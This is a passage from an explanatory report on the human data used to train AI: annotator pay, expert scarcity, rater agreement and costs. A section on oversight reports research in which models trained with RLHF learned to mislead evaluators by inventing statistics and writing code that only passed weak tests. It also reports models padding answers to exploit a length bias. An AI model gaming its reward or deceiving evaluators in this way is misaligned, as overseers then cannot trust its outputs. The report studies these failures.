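Vendors pay very different rates for different kinds of knowledge. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is for people who have or are working towards a master's degree, or who have two to three years of work experience. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes another Mercor listing, for experienced financial advisers. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path* and *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarise Bloomberg's 2025 reporting on a wider range of jobs.

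| Annotators | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Generalists at Mercor | $50–60 |
| Graduates with specialised knowledge (2025) | $30–160 |
| Mercor roles such as medical secretary, film director and private detective (2025) | $20–185 |
| Financial advisers at Mercor (2026) | $90–150 |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners at Surge (2025) | up to $1,000 |

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) found platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more.

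Advertised rates in 2026 look much like those of 2025. If labs were competing for a shrinking pool of professionals, rates should have climbed, so this suggests that any shortage isn't getting rapidly worse. But a handful of listings is weak evidence about prices, and a lab that badly needs a rare specialist may never advertise.

Most experts are already busy. Suppose a hospital pharmacist earns $70 an hour. A vendor offering $100 can probably hire the pharmacist for a few evenings, but is unlikely to get them full time, because the hospital job has guaranteed hours and will still exist next year. In its listing for generalists, Mercor asks for 10 to 20 hours a week and warns that projects may end early. Those terms suit people who have a second income or no better offer, but they suit busy specialists much less, which may be why Surge pays chief executives up to $1,000 an hour.

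Vendors have far more people registered than working at any given time. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor, the company he runs, has "more than five million experts in our network". He was announcing a $750 million investment, so he had an incentive to give a large number. Dzieza's feature, from earlier in 2026, cites Mercor's own figure of around 30,000 professionals working in a given week, less than 1% of that network.

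Many of the 30,000 don't work much either. Kim, in *Mercor*, a profile published by the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, puts average pay in October 2025 at $85 an hour and total payments to contractors at more than $1.5 million a day. If Mercor paid that amount seven days a week to 30,000 people, each of them worked about four hours:

$$\frac{\$1{,}500{,}000 \times 7}{\$85 \times 30{,}000} \approx 4.1 \text{ hours a week}$$

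That equals about 3,100 people working 40-hour weeks. The estimate is rough, because the published figures are rounded and the lowest-paid contractors may work the longest hours. Even so, the figures would have to be off by a factor of five for the average contractor to be working close to half-time.

Other vendors also have large networks. According to Kim, Surge has about a million annotators, and Handshake, a careers platform for students, has 18 million students and alumni. When Handshake began hiring AI trainers, it recruited just over 1,000 in six months, according to Slashdot.

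Perhaps so few registered people are working because most aren't good enough, or perhaps there isn't enough work. Dzieza's interviews point to a lack of work, at least for writers and generalists. When new tasks appeared, annotators dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out. A former journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya, applied for dozens of projects and got three.

### Managing experts and checking their work

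One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is. A founder also said that revenue was limited only by how fast the company could produce more tasks that were good enough. A researcher at a newer AI lab had trouble finding people to oversee the work. These are the opinions of a few people, and anyone who sells expert labour would like customers to think that experts are easy to get. But sellers gain nothing by admitting that quality control is hard, so that claim is more convincing.

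The benchmarks also support the claim that experts are scarce, because so much of the effort went into review. If a pharmacist spends eight hours writing a prescription task and other pharmacists then give it five one-hour reviews, as might happen with a GDPval task, review takes up 5 of the 13 hours. A lab that doubles its writers also has to double its reviewers. The reviewers need to be at least as good as the writers, so the lab has to take its best pharmacists off writing.

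Reviewers also have to notice when an annotator submits a chatbot's work. A lab that pays $100 an hour for a pharmacist's knowledge and receives a chatbot's answer could have produced that answer itself, with the same mistakes, for almost nothing. Vendors forbid this, but their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen it out. One retail specialist's job was to write requests that a model would fail at. The target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. The specialist began asking Copilot and ChatGPT for requests that they couldn't handle, and then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

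Better screening of applicants wouldn't have prevented this, because screening can establish that someone is a pharmacist but not that the pharmacist wrote the rubric. According to Kim, an AI interviewer questions each Mercor candidate for 20 minutes, and those selected for a project then go through identity and background checks. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025.

In many fields, people with the right credentials are fairly easy to hire, but expert work that another expert has checked is scarce. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize builds RL environments, argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that another kind of expert labour is also scarce. In their account, simple labelling by low-paid workers could teach early models the basics, but today's models struggle with long and complicated projects. An environment that trains a model to do an infrastructure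 engineer's whole job has to test whether the systems the model builds survive failures, stay secure and cope with growth, not just whether they pass a few simple tests. Designing such an environment takes months of continuous attention, so they want full-time specialists and think even highly skilled contractors won't do if they work only occasionally. They call experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress.

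Mechanize was recruiting engineers for this work when it published the essay, and the essay relies on examples instead of measurements. But it identifies a shortage that a vendor's five million registered experts can't fix. Thirty thousand people working four hours a week can produce many comparisons and short rubrics, but they would struggle to share one long project because each newcomer would have to relearn what the previous person had worked out.

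BigFinanceBench, however, is evidence that experts who each contribute only a small amount can still write tasks that frontier models find difficult. Its contributors averaged less than one question a week, yet the best AI system earned only 58.8% of the available points when Wang and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, almost a year after the essay. But a finance question with a one-line answer is much easier to write in a few sittings than a simulation of months spent running a company's servers.

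### How working conditions waste skill

Annotation work stops and starts because labs buy data in batches. A lab that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch, and the vendor recruits chemists. Work pauses while the lab trains on the data. When work resumes, the lab may want only organic chemists, or it may have moved on to biology. Vendors often get little warning themselves. A senior employee at one told Dzieza that when a purchase falls through, a thousand trained people can suddenly have nothing to do.

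Katya's first project at Mercor paused two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Most of the annotators Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding and paid less over time. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job for $16. Thousands joined. A company probably wouldn't treat people this way if it had trouble replacing them, so any shortage doesn't extend to general work like tagging videos.

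Monitoring adds to the pressure. Annotators at Mercor install Insightful, a program that tracks what they do on their computers, and the company can deduct time it classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and stop people using AI. A television writer who was afraid of losing his place for working too slowly switched it off while he read the instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. The vendor's records would then have understated how long the task took. The retail specialist also switched it off before using the chatbots.

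When annotators leave, the vendor loses what they learned on the project. A pharmacist who has spent a month on warfarin questions knows the latest version of the instructions, how the team settled the odd cases and which mistakes the model tends to make. A replacement with the same degree would have to learn all of this. Confidentiality agreements make the loss worse, because annotators can describe their past work only in vague terms, so a skilled rubric writer who moves to another vendor may look like a beginner. Mercor does reuse assessment results across similar roles, according to Kim, so the company keeps some record of a person's ability.

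Annotators filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, by Dzieza's count. All three claim that Mercor controls its workers so closely that they are employees, not independent contractors. Surge and Scale AI have faced similar suits. Contractors have no right to overtime pay or paid leave, and keeping them on standby costs the vendor nothing. A ruling in the annotators' favour would raise the cost of annotation, but it would also give vendors a reason to plan the work better and keep people longer.

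Mercor told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Some annotators do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. People with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and interviews can't measure how common turnover is or how much it harms the data. Turnover may do little harm in routine tagging, but it should matter more for long rubrics and environments, where a newcomer has more to learn.

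### Whether job losses enlarge the supply

Many skilled people accept these terms because they have lost other work. In 2025, cuts to US research funding and a weak market for entry-level jobs were pushing graduates towards AI training, according to Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this alongside full-time jobs. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, mentions a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024. Journalists are useful to AI companies because judging whether a text is clear and accurate is essentially editorial work, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

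Given these reports, job losses are probably enlarging the supply, though the reports describe who does the work and don't show how many would have done it anyway. The new supply is also uneven. Several of Dzieza's interviewees blamed AI for the loss of their previous work in copywriting, illustration and television. AI tends to replace people in fields where models are already good and labs need human examples less, and an unemployed copywriter doesn't have the medical training to check an answer about warfarin.

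Finance may be an exception, since former bankers are available and models still make mistakes that bankers can catch. In other fields, vendors may not need the expertise that people looking for work have. After the linguist's project ended, he searched for another but found only requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers, and five months later he was still out of work.

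## How reliable human judgements are

If two pharmacists review the same answer about warfarin and one calls it safe while the other calls it dangerous, a model trained on both labels will learn something wrong from one of them. Disagreement between experts therefore reduces what a lab gets from each hour of their work, which matters more when experts are scarce.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance. If two pharmacists each called 95% of answers safe at random, without reading them, they would agree on about 90%.

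Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A$ is the raw agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two pharmacists' judgements of two sets of 100 answers.

| | Mixed answers | Mostly safe answers |
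|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 40 | 70 |
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 10 |
| Only the first says safe | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says safe | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In the mostly safe set, each pharmacist says "safe" 80 times, so chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The pharmacists disagree on 20 answers in each set, but chance could explain more of their agreement in the mostly safe set.

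Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, becomes unstable when nearly every label is the same, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out about its ratings of machine-written legal summaries. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged most answers from two small models to be wrong. They had high raw agreement on these models' answers but a lower chance-corrected score. It is safer to look at both raw agreement and a chance-corrected score.

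Kappa is simpler to estimate for comparisons between two answers. If the lab shuffles which answer appears first, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is roughly $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the share of comparisons on which the raters agree. *Human or Synthetic* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement and kappa for two of the researchers, who each judged 50 comparisons per task. They agreed on 80% of comparisons of chatbot answers, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 60% of comparisons of summaries, with a kappa of 0.21. The formula gives 0.60 and 0.20.

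For larger groups of annotators or graded scales, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Another option is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers.

### How often annotators agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarising text, reports that annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers were not much more consistent, agreeing on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion evidently settled many disagreements, although it may also have led some people to give way.

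Ouyang and colleagues report similar agreement for InstructGPT. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not produced any of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

In Anthropic's first large dataset, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had picked crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model, expecting good writers to be good judges as well.

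More careful selection doesn't seem to have raised these numbers much. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, annotators needed a degree and had to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. Only 16 of the 50 people who took this test joined the project, and their average agreement was 67%. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks agreed 71% of the time, though they spent over an hour on each comparison. These projects used different tasks, so they don't show a trend. Models also improved over this period, which makes comparisons harder.

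One recent dataset looks far more reliable, partly because of how it was filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. The team collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filter would raise agreement even among five people choosing at random. The team also recruited specialists and removed poor performers, so some of the agreement is probably real, but the published figure doesn't show how much.

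### What noise costs

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

At 63% agreement, $q$ is about 0.75, so each annotator gets one comparison in four wrong. Now suppose that answers naming a safer painkiller really are better in 70% of pairs. In the annotators' labels, they win only about 60% of the time:

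$$0.70 \times 0.755 + 0.30 \times 0.245 \approx 0.60$$

The pattern that the reward model has to learn was 20 percentage points away from a coin flip, and is now only 10. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a pattern half as strong takes four times as many. In general, compared with perfect labels, the lab needs

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

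times as many comparisons. At 63% agreement, that is 3.8.

| Agreement | Example | Accuracy of each annotator | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | OpenAI researchers after discussion | 97% | 1.1 |
| 77% | InstructGPT's separate group | 87% | 1.8 |
| 71% | GDPval's professionals | 82% | 2.4 |
| 67% | HREF's annotators | 79% | 2.9 |
| 63% | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 75% | 3.8 |

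These figures are approximate. For example, GDPval's graders could call a tie, which the formula ignores. The 63% figure also compares researchers with crowdworkers, and the calculation assumes that both groups make mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be 63% instead of 75%, and the lab would need about 15 times as many comparisons.

When training a chatbot, it is affordable to collect two or three times as many comparisons to make up for unreliable judgements. The extra comparisons are a bigger problem when the annotators are professionals who need an hour for each one. At the 71% agreement between experts in GDPval, a developer has to pay for about two and a half hours of work to get as much information as one perfectly reliable comparison would provide.

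A lab could instead ask three people about each pair and take the majority view. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this, annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts about 78% if everyone makes mistakes independently and at the same rate, so the assumption of independence seems reasonable for those summaries. But majority votes are inefficient for training a reward model. At 72% agreement, matching one perfect label takes 2.3 single judgements, or 1.4 pairs judged by majorities of three, which is 4.2 judgements. If new pairs are cheap, a lab does better to show each of three pharmacists a different pair. Repeated judgements are more useful in a benchmark, where each item has to be right.

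The calculation fails in some important cases, such as when annotators make the same mistake. The formula for $A$ gives the same result for $q$ and $1-q$, so annotators who are wrong three times out of four agree with each other as often as those who are right three times out of four. More comparisons from the first group would only push the reward model further towards the wrong answer.

Mistakes may also cluster on the hard pairs. If half the pairs are hard, and two pharmacists agree on every easy pair but guess on the hard ones, their average agreement is 75%. The formula then implies buying twice as many comparisons, but the model would learn nothing about the hard pairs from more guesses.

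Finally, a comparison may have no right answer. Lambert notes that people's preferences change over time and with the way a question is framed, so the same annotator may choose differently later. Whether disagreement is a problem depends on the annotator's role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test when annotators apply the lab's rules or report facts. But a panel chosen to represent the public should disagree where the public does.

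### Why qualified experts disagree

The largest body of evidence on expert disagreement comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgements were positive, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4.

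Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most erratic physicians, the disagreement rate fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones.

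The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked relevant context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. One pharmacist might assume that the patient on warfarin is a healthy 40-year-old and another that she is 80 and has had a stomach ulcer, and both could be right about the patient they imagined. A lab could prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing facts. But missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

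Some disagreement among medical experts is normal in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, but only 48% of the time for one borderline type.

Psychiatrists agree even less when they rate chatbots' answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Disagreement was high on answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage, and lowest on answers about ADHD.

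The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 for how clearly the chatbot set out its limits, because this psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view, and hiring 30 more psychiatrists would only show how common each view is. The lab could instead decide whether its chatbot has to say that it's an AI, and then almost anyone could check whether an answer meets that standard.

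This was a small panel, and other studies of emotional support have mixed results. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on how well answers soothed the user and 0.69 on how well they reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on a quality called Endorse. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts' median reliability on several aspects of empathy was about 0.3 to 0.5.

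Low agreement between raters can also change which skills a lab trains a model on. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot with scores for specific clinical skills. Its developers left out the scores for guided discovery and the application of cognitive behavioural techniques because raters agreed too little about them. This made the reward more reliable, but the model got no direct reward for two skills that matter in this kind of therapy.

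Lawyers grading the same essay can disagree widely when the grading rules don't cover an answer. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners grade the same 15 essays, five on each of three questions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.36 overall, 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34 on the other, which is worse than chance. On that question, some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the exception in company law that decided the case. The official grading rules didn't cover this, so two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave them 1 or 2.

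Fifteen essays are too few to show how often examiners disagree, but the study does identify the cause, and adding one sentence to the rules would probably remove it. Finding this gap in the rules required paying three examiners to grade the same essays, so a lab that sends each essay to a single expert would miss it.

Annotators agree more on other legal tasks. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), law graduates, students and lawyers judged whether AI systems complied with EU law. The benchmark's developers considered their agreement, an alpha of 0.65, moderate but too low for strong conclusions. The two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* were within one point of each other on at least 89% of ratings. They were rating fairly concrete qualities, such as whether a summary used proper legal language, and nearly all the summaries were good.

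### Mistakes that people share

Mistakes that annotators share change what the model learns, while random ones cost the lab money. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though they could have checked the links with one click.

Anthropic's reward model also scored confident but wrong answers too highly. The researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, while the other explained the system fluently but put the total number of electors at 270. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model scored the second answer much higher. It had been trained only on model-written answers, so these two were unlike its training data, but its three most confident mistakes on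 that test were all of this kind.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, were long or agreed with the user's opinion. If a patient writes "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?", an annotator who shares that mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees.

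Even a slight bias can have a large effect once a model trains against it. Suppose that between two equally good answers, annotators pick one that is twice as long 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a difference in score of

$$\log \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

If the reward model adds 0.20 each time an answer doubles in length, stretching an answer from 100 words to 800 adds 0.60, as much as a real improvement that 65% of annotators would prefer. Padding is easier than improving the medical advice, so the language model learns to pad. Almost every answer can end up longer even though the annotators' choices were close to 50–50. Wen and colleagues mention a real case in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer and worse answers.

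The way a lab collects its data can have a similar effect. For one dataset, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful answer. A model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but not how to handle a sensitive conversation well. Early models trained on them told users to seek therapy or other professional help whenever the users expressed any displeasure.

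Annotators' judgements may also depend on the vendor they work through. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators working through Scale AI mostly expressed strong preferences, while those working through another vendor, Translated, more often rated one answer only slightly better. The Translated annotators worked on different prompts in other languages, so the difference may not come from the vendors' training.

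These biases are hard to detect using the dataset alone. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, then trained a language model to score well on one and used the other as a check. The two scores agreed at first and then diverged, which showed that the language model was exploiting quirks of the first reward model. But the same crowdworkers had labelled both halves, so a preference for convincing-looking links would have raised both scores and not shown up as a difference between them.

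### When the model knows more than the annotator

A pharmacist who tends to prefer long answers can overcome this by reading carefully, but only if she can tell which answer is right. Wen and colleagues tested what RLHF does when evaluators often can't tell whether an answer is correct.

In one experiment, 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged a model's answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two possible answers to each question and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes. They compared each model before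 and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

The reading model was trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

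| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

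People approved the models' work more often after RLHF, but the models barely got more answers right. The reading model learned to invent statistics and keep its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators put in no less effort, since they spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the original models'. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less.

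An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. It puts $q$ in the noise calculation below a half, so buying more of these judgements would make the reward model worse.

Wen's experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement. The models had only 7 billion parameters and didn't really know more than their evaluators, who mainly lacked time. But current models know more than most annotators about most subjects, and paid annotators often work under time pressure, like the retail specialist whose target time kept shrinking.

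### Helping people find the mistakes

To help annotators, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out problems in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, and the researchers trained the model on these examples. Annotators could check a critique against a known bug, and they agreed with each other more when they had a description of it.

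CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors preferred its critiques of naturally occurring mistakes to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant programming library, so part of CriticGPT's advantage came from gaps in their expertise.

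The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People who used its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second annotators did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have led some annotators to mark down a good answer. Even so, a fair amount of the "flawless" data evidently had serious faults that the first annotator had missed.

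The researchers didn't test whether training on these better-checked labels produced better models. They also warned that a critic might replace people's scattered mistakes with consistent ones, which would be worse for training.

Later research supports this warning. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the Thai essays, in addition to the three examiners. On the disputed essays, 22 of the models gave scores in or near the range used by the two more lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the stricter one. The models came from different companies and ranged from small to very large. If the examiners had graded with help from any of these models, their disagreement might have disappeared from the data, along with the evidence that the rules had a gap.

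An AI tool can help annotators without giving its own opinion. The tool in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) splits a legal answer into separate pieces of information, and a lawyer judges each one. Two lawyers' agreement about correctness rose by 11% compared with scoring whole answers out of five. The change of scale may explain part of this, but smaller questions are usually easier to answer consistently, which is also the idea behind rubrics.

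Language models may already be better judges than crowdworkers. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well AI assistants respected users' control over their own decisions. Individual crowdworkers agreed poorly with the average of the others, with an alpha of 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average much better, at 0.58. When the benchmark's developers read the disputed cases, they tended to agree with the model. They weren't neutral, because they had built the benchmark around a model judge, but they had more time and knowledge than the crowdworkers.

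### What people can still oversee

RLHF is partly a form of oversight, because people see what a model does and discourage what they dislike. This works for faults they notice. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on reading a few answers themselves, because arguments that mislead annotators may mislead them too. They also tried a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own models it did little better than guessing.

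A lab can help annotators judge more accurately by buying fewer judgements and spending more on each. It could give a pharmacist half an hour instead of five minutes, along with the patient's full history, a reference answer and an assistant that lists claims to check. Hiring more generalists wouldn't correct mistakes they all make. These changes use more expert time per label, so the need for skilled people grows as models improve, even if the number of labels falls.

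Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are right, so the lab also has to measure their accuracy. Two pharmacists who each approve 90% of persuasive wrong answers will agree on at least 80% of them, which is more often than most of the annotators in the studies above agreed. The lab could use OpenAI's method of planting mistakes in some answers, then count how many the pharmacists find. But people can only plant mistakes they know how to make. As McAleese and colleagues acknowledge, the bugs that contractors inserted differed from those that models make, and the difference is likely to grow as models learn things their annotators don't know.

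## What human data costs compared with computing power

Giving a pharmacist half an hour instead of five minutes to judge an answer makes each judgement six times as expensive. Whether a lab can afford this depends on the price of the pharmacist's time and on how the cost of data compares with that of computing power, the other large expense in training. Labs rarely publish either figure, so most of the numbers come from leaks, interviews and people with a commercial interest.

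### What labs pay for each item

Lambert estimated in *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, early 2025) that a preference comparison cost $5 to $20 when made by a person and less than a cent when made by a language model.

The best evidence on the price of reinforcement learning tasks comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people on calls and nine more by text or email. Several of them put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder had mostly seen prices in that range and thought $20,000 would be rare. The few tasks at that price were complex software engineering tasks. A researcher at a newer lab, who had no reason to overstate prices, gave the same range as the sellers.

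The simulated software that a task runs in costs extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. Labs can spread these costs over many tasks. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000. Labs also reuse the copies for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost only $2 million per hundred.

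An hour of an expert's time costs the lab more than the expert receives. Kim's profile of Mercor gives average pay of $85 an hour in October 2025. Mercor's gross margin that year, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information. If those direct costs were almost entirely pay, labs were charged roughly

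$$\frac{\$85}{1 - 0.27} \approx \$116 \text{ an hour}$$

| What the lab buys | Approximate price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison | $5–20 | early 2025 | Interconnects |
| An hour of an expert's time | $116 | late 2025 | calculated from Kim and 茄子 |
| A task for reinforcement learning | $200–2,000 | early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | $20,000 | early 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
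| A copy of a complicated product | $300,000 | early 2026 | Barber and Denain |

Some experts cost much more than the average. According to figures from Labelbox, another data vendor, cited by the news site ForkLog, about 20% of its contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned over $120. Labelbox also expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months. Vendors benefit when customers expect prices to rise, and the advertised 2026 rates of $90 to $150 for financial advisers had not yet reached that level.

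### Why the prices vary so much

A comparison can cost anything from about a dollar to a few hundred dollars, depending mostly on how long it takes. At $116 an hour, $5 buys less than three minutes of an expert's time and $20 buys about ten. That is enough to choose between two short answers about warfarin, but one of GDPval's hour-long comparisons would cost more than $116 at the same rate. Because graders disagree, a lab would have to spend about $280 on these longer comparisons to learn as much as it would from a single perfectly reliable one. At the other extreme, a three-minute comparison by someone who earns $16 an hour costs 80 cents in wages.

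By the same arithmetic, a prescription task that takes pharmacists 13 hours to write and review would cost about $1,500, near the top of the range that Barber and Denain heard. $200 buys less than two hours of expert time, so a task sold at that price can't have had nearly as much work put into it unless the seller recovers the cost from several customers. Sellers often do sell the same task to more than one lab, and they charge much more for exclusive use.

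Some tasks need hardly any expert time. Programmers who fix a bug in a public project often add a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and a lab can turn the fix into a task with the test as its grader. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated system that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Fewer than 5% of the changes passed the checks, but nobody had to write the changes specially. Mathematics problems are also relatively cheap, according to Barber and Denain, because they don't need a simulated program around them. Hospital work lacks the advantages of public code, because patient files are private and rarely come with a test.

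Labs can avoid the vendor's margin by hiring annotators themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own data team for this reason, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has recruited "AI tutors" since it started. In-house data may look cheaper than it is, because the cost of finding and managing annotators appears under salaries rather than data spending.

### What Meta spent on post-training

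In the same Interconnects post, Lambert estimates what Meta spent on post-training three generations of its Llama models.

| Model | Date | Estimated cost of post-training | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | early 2023 | far less than $1 million | fine-tuning on instructions only |
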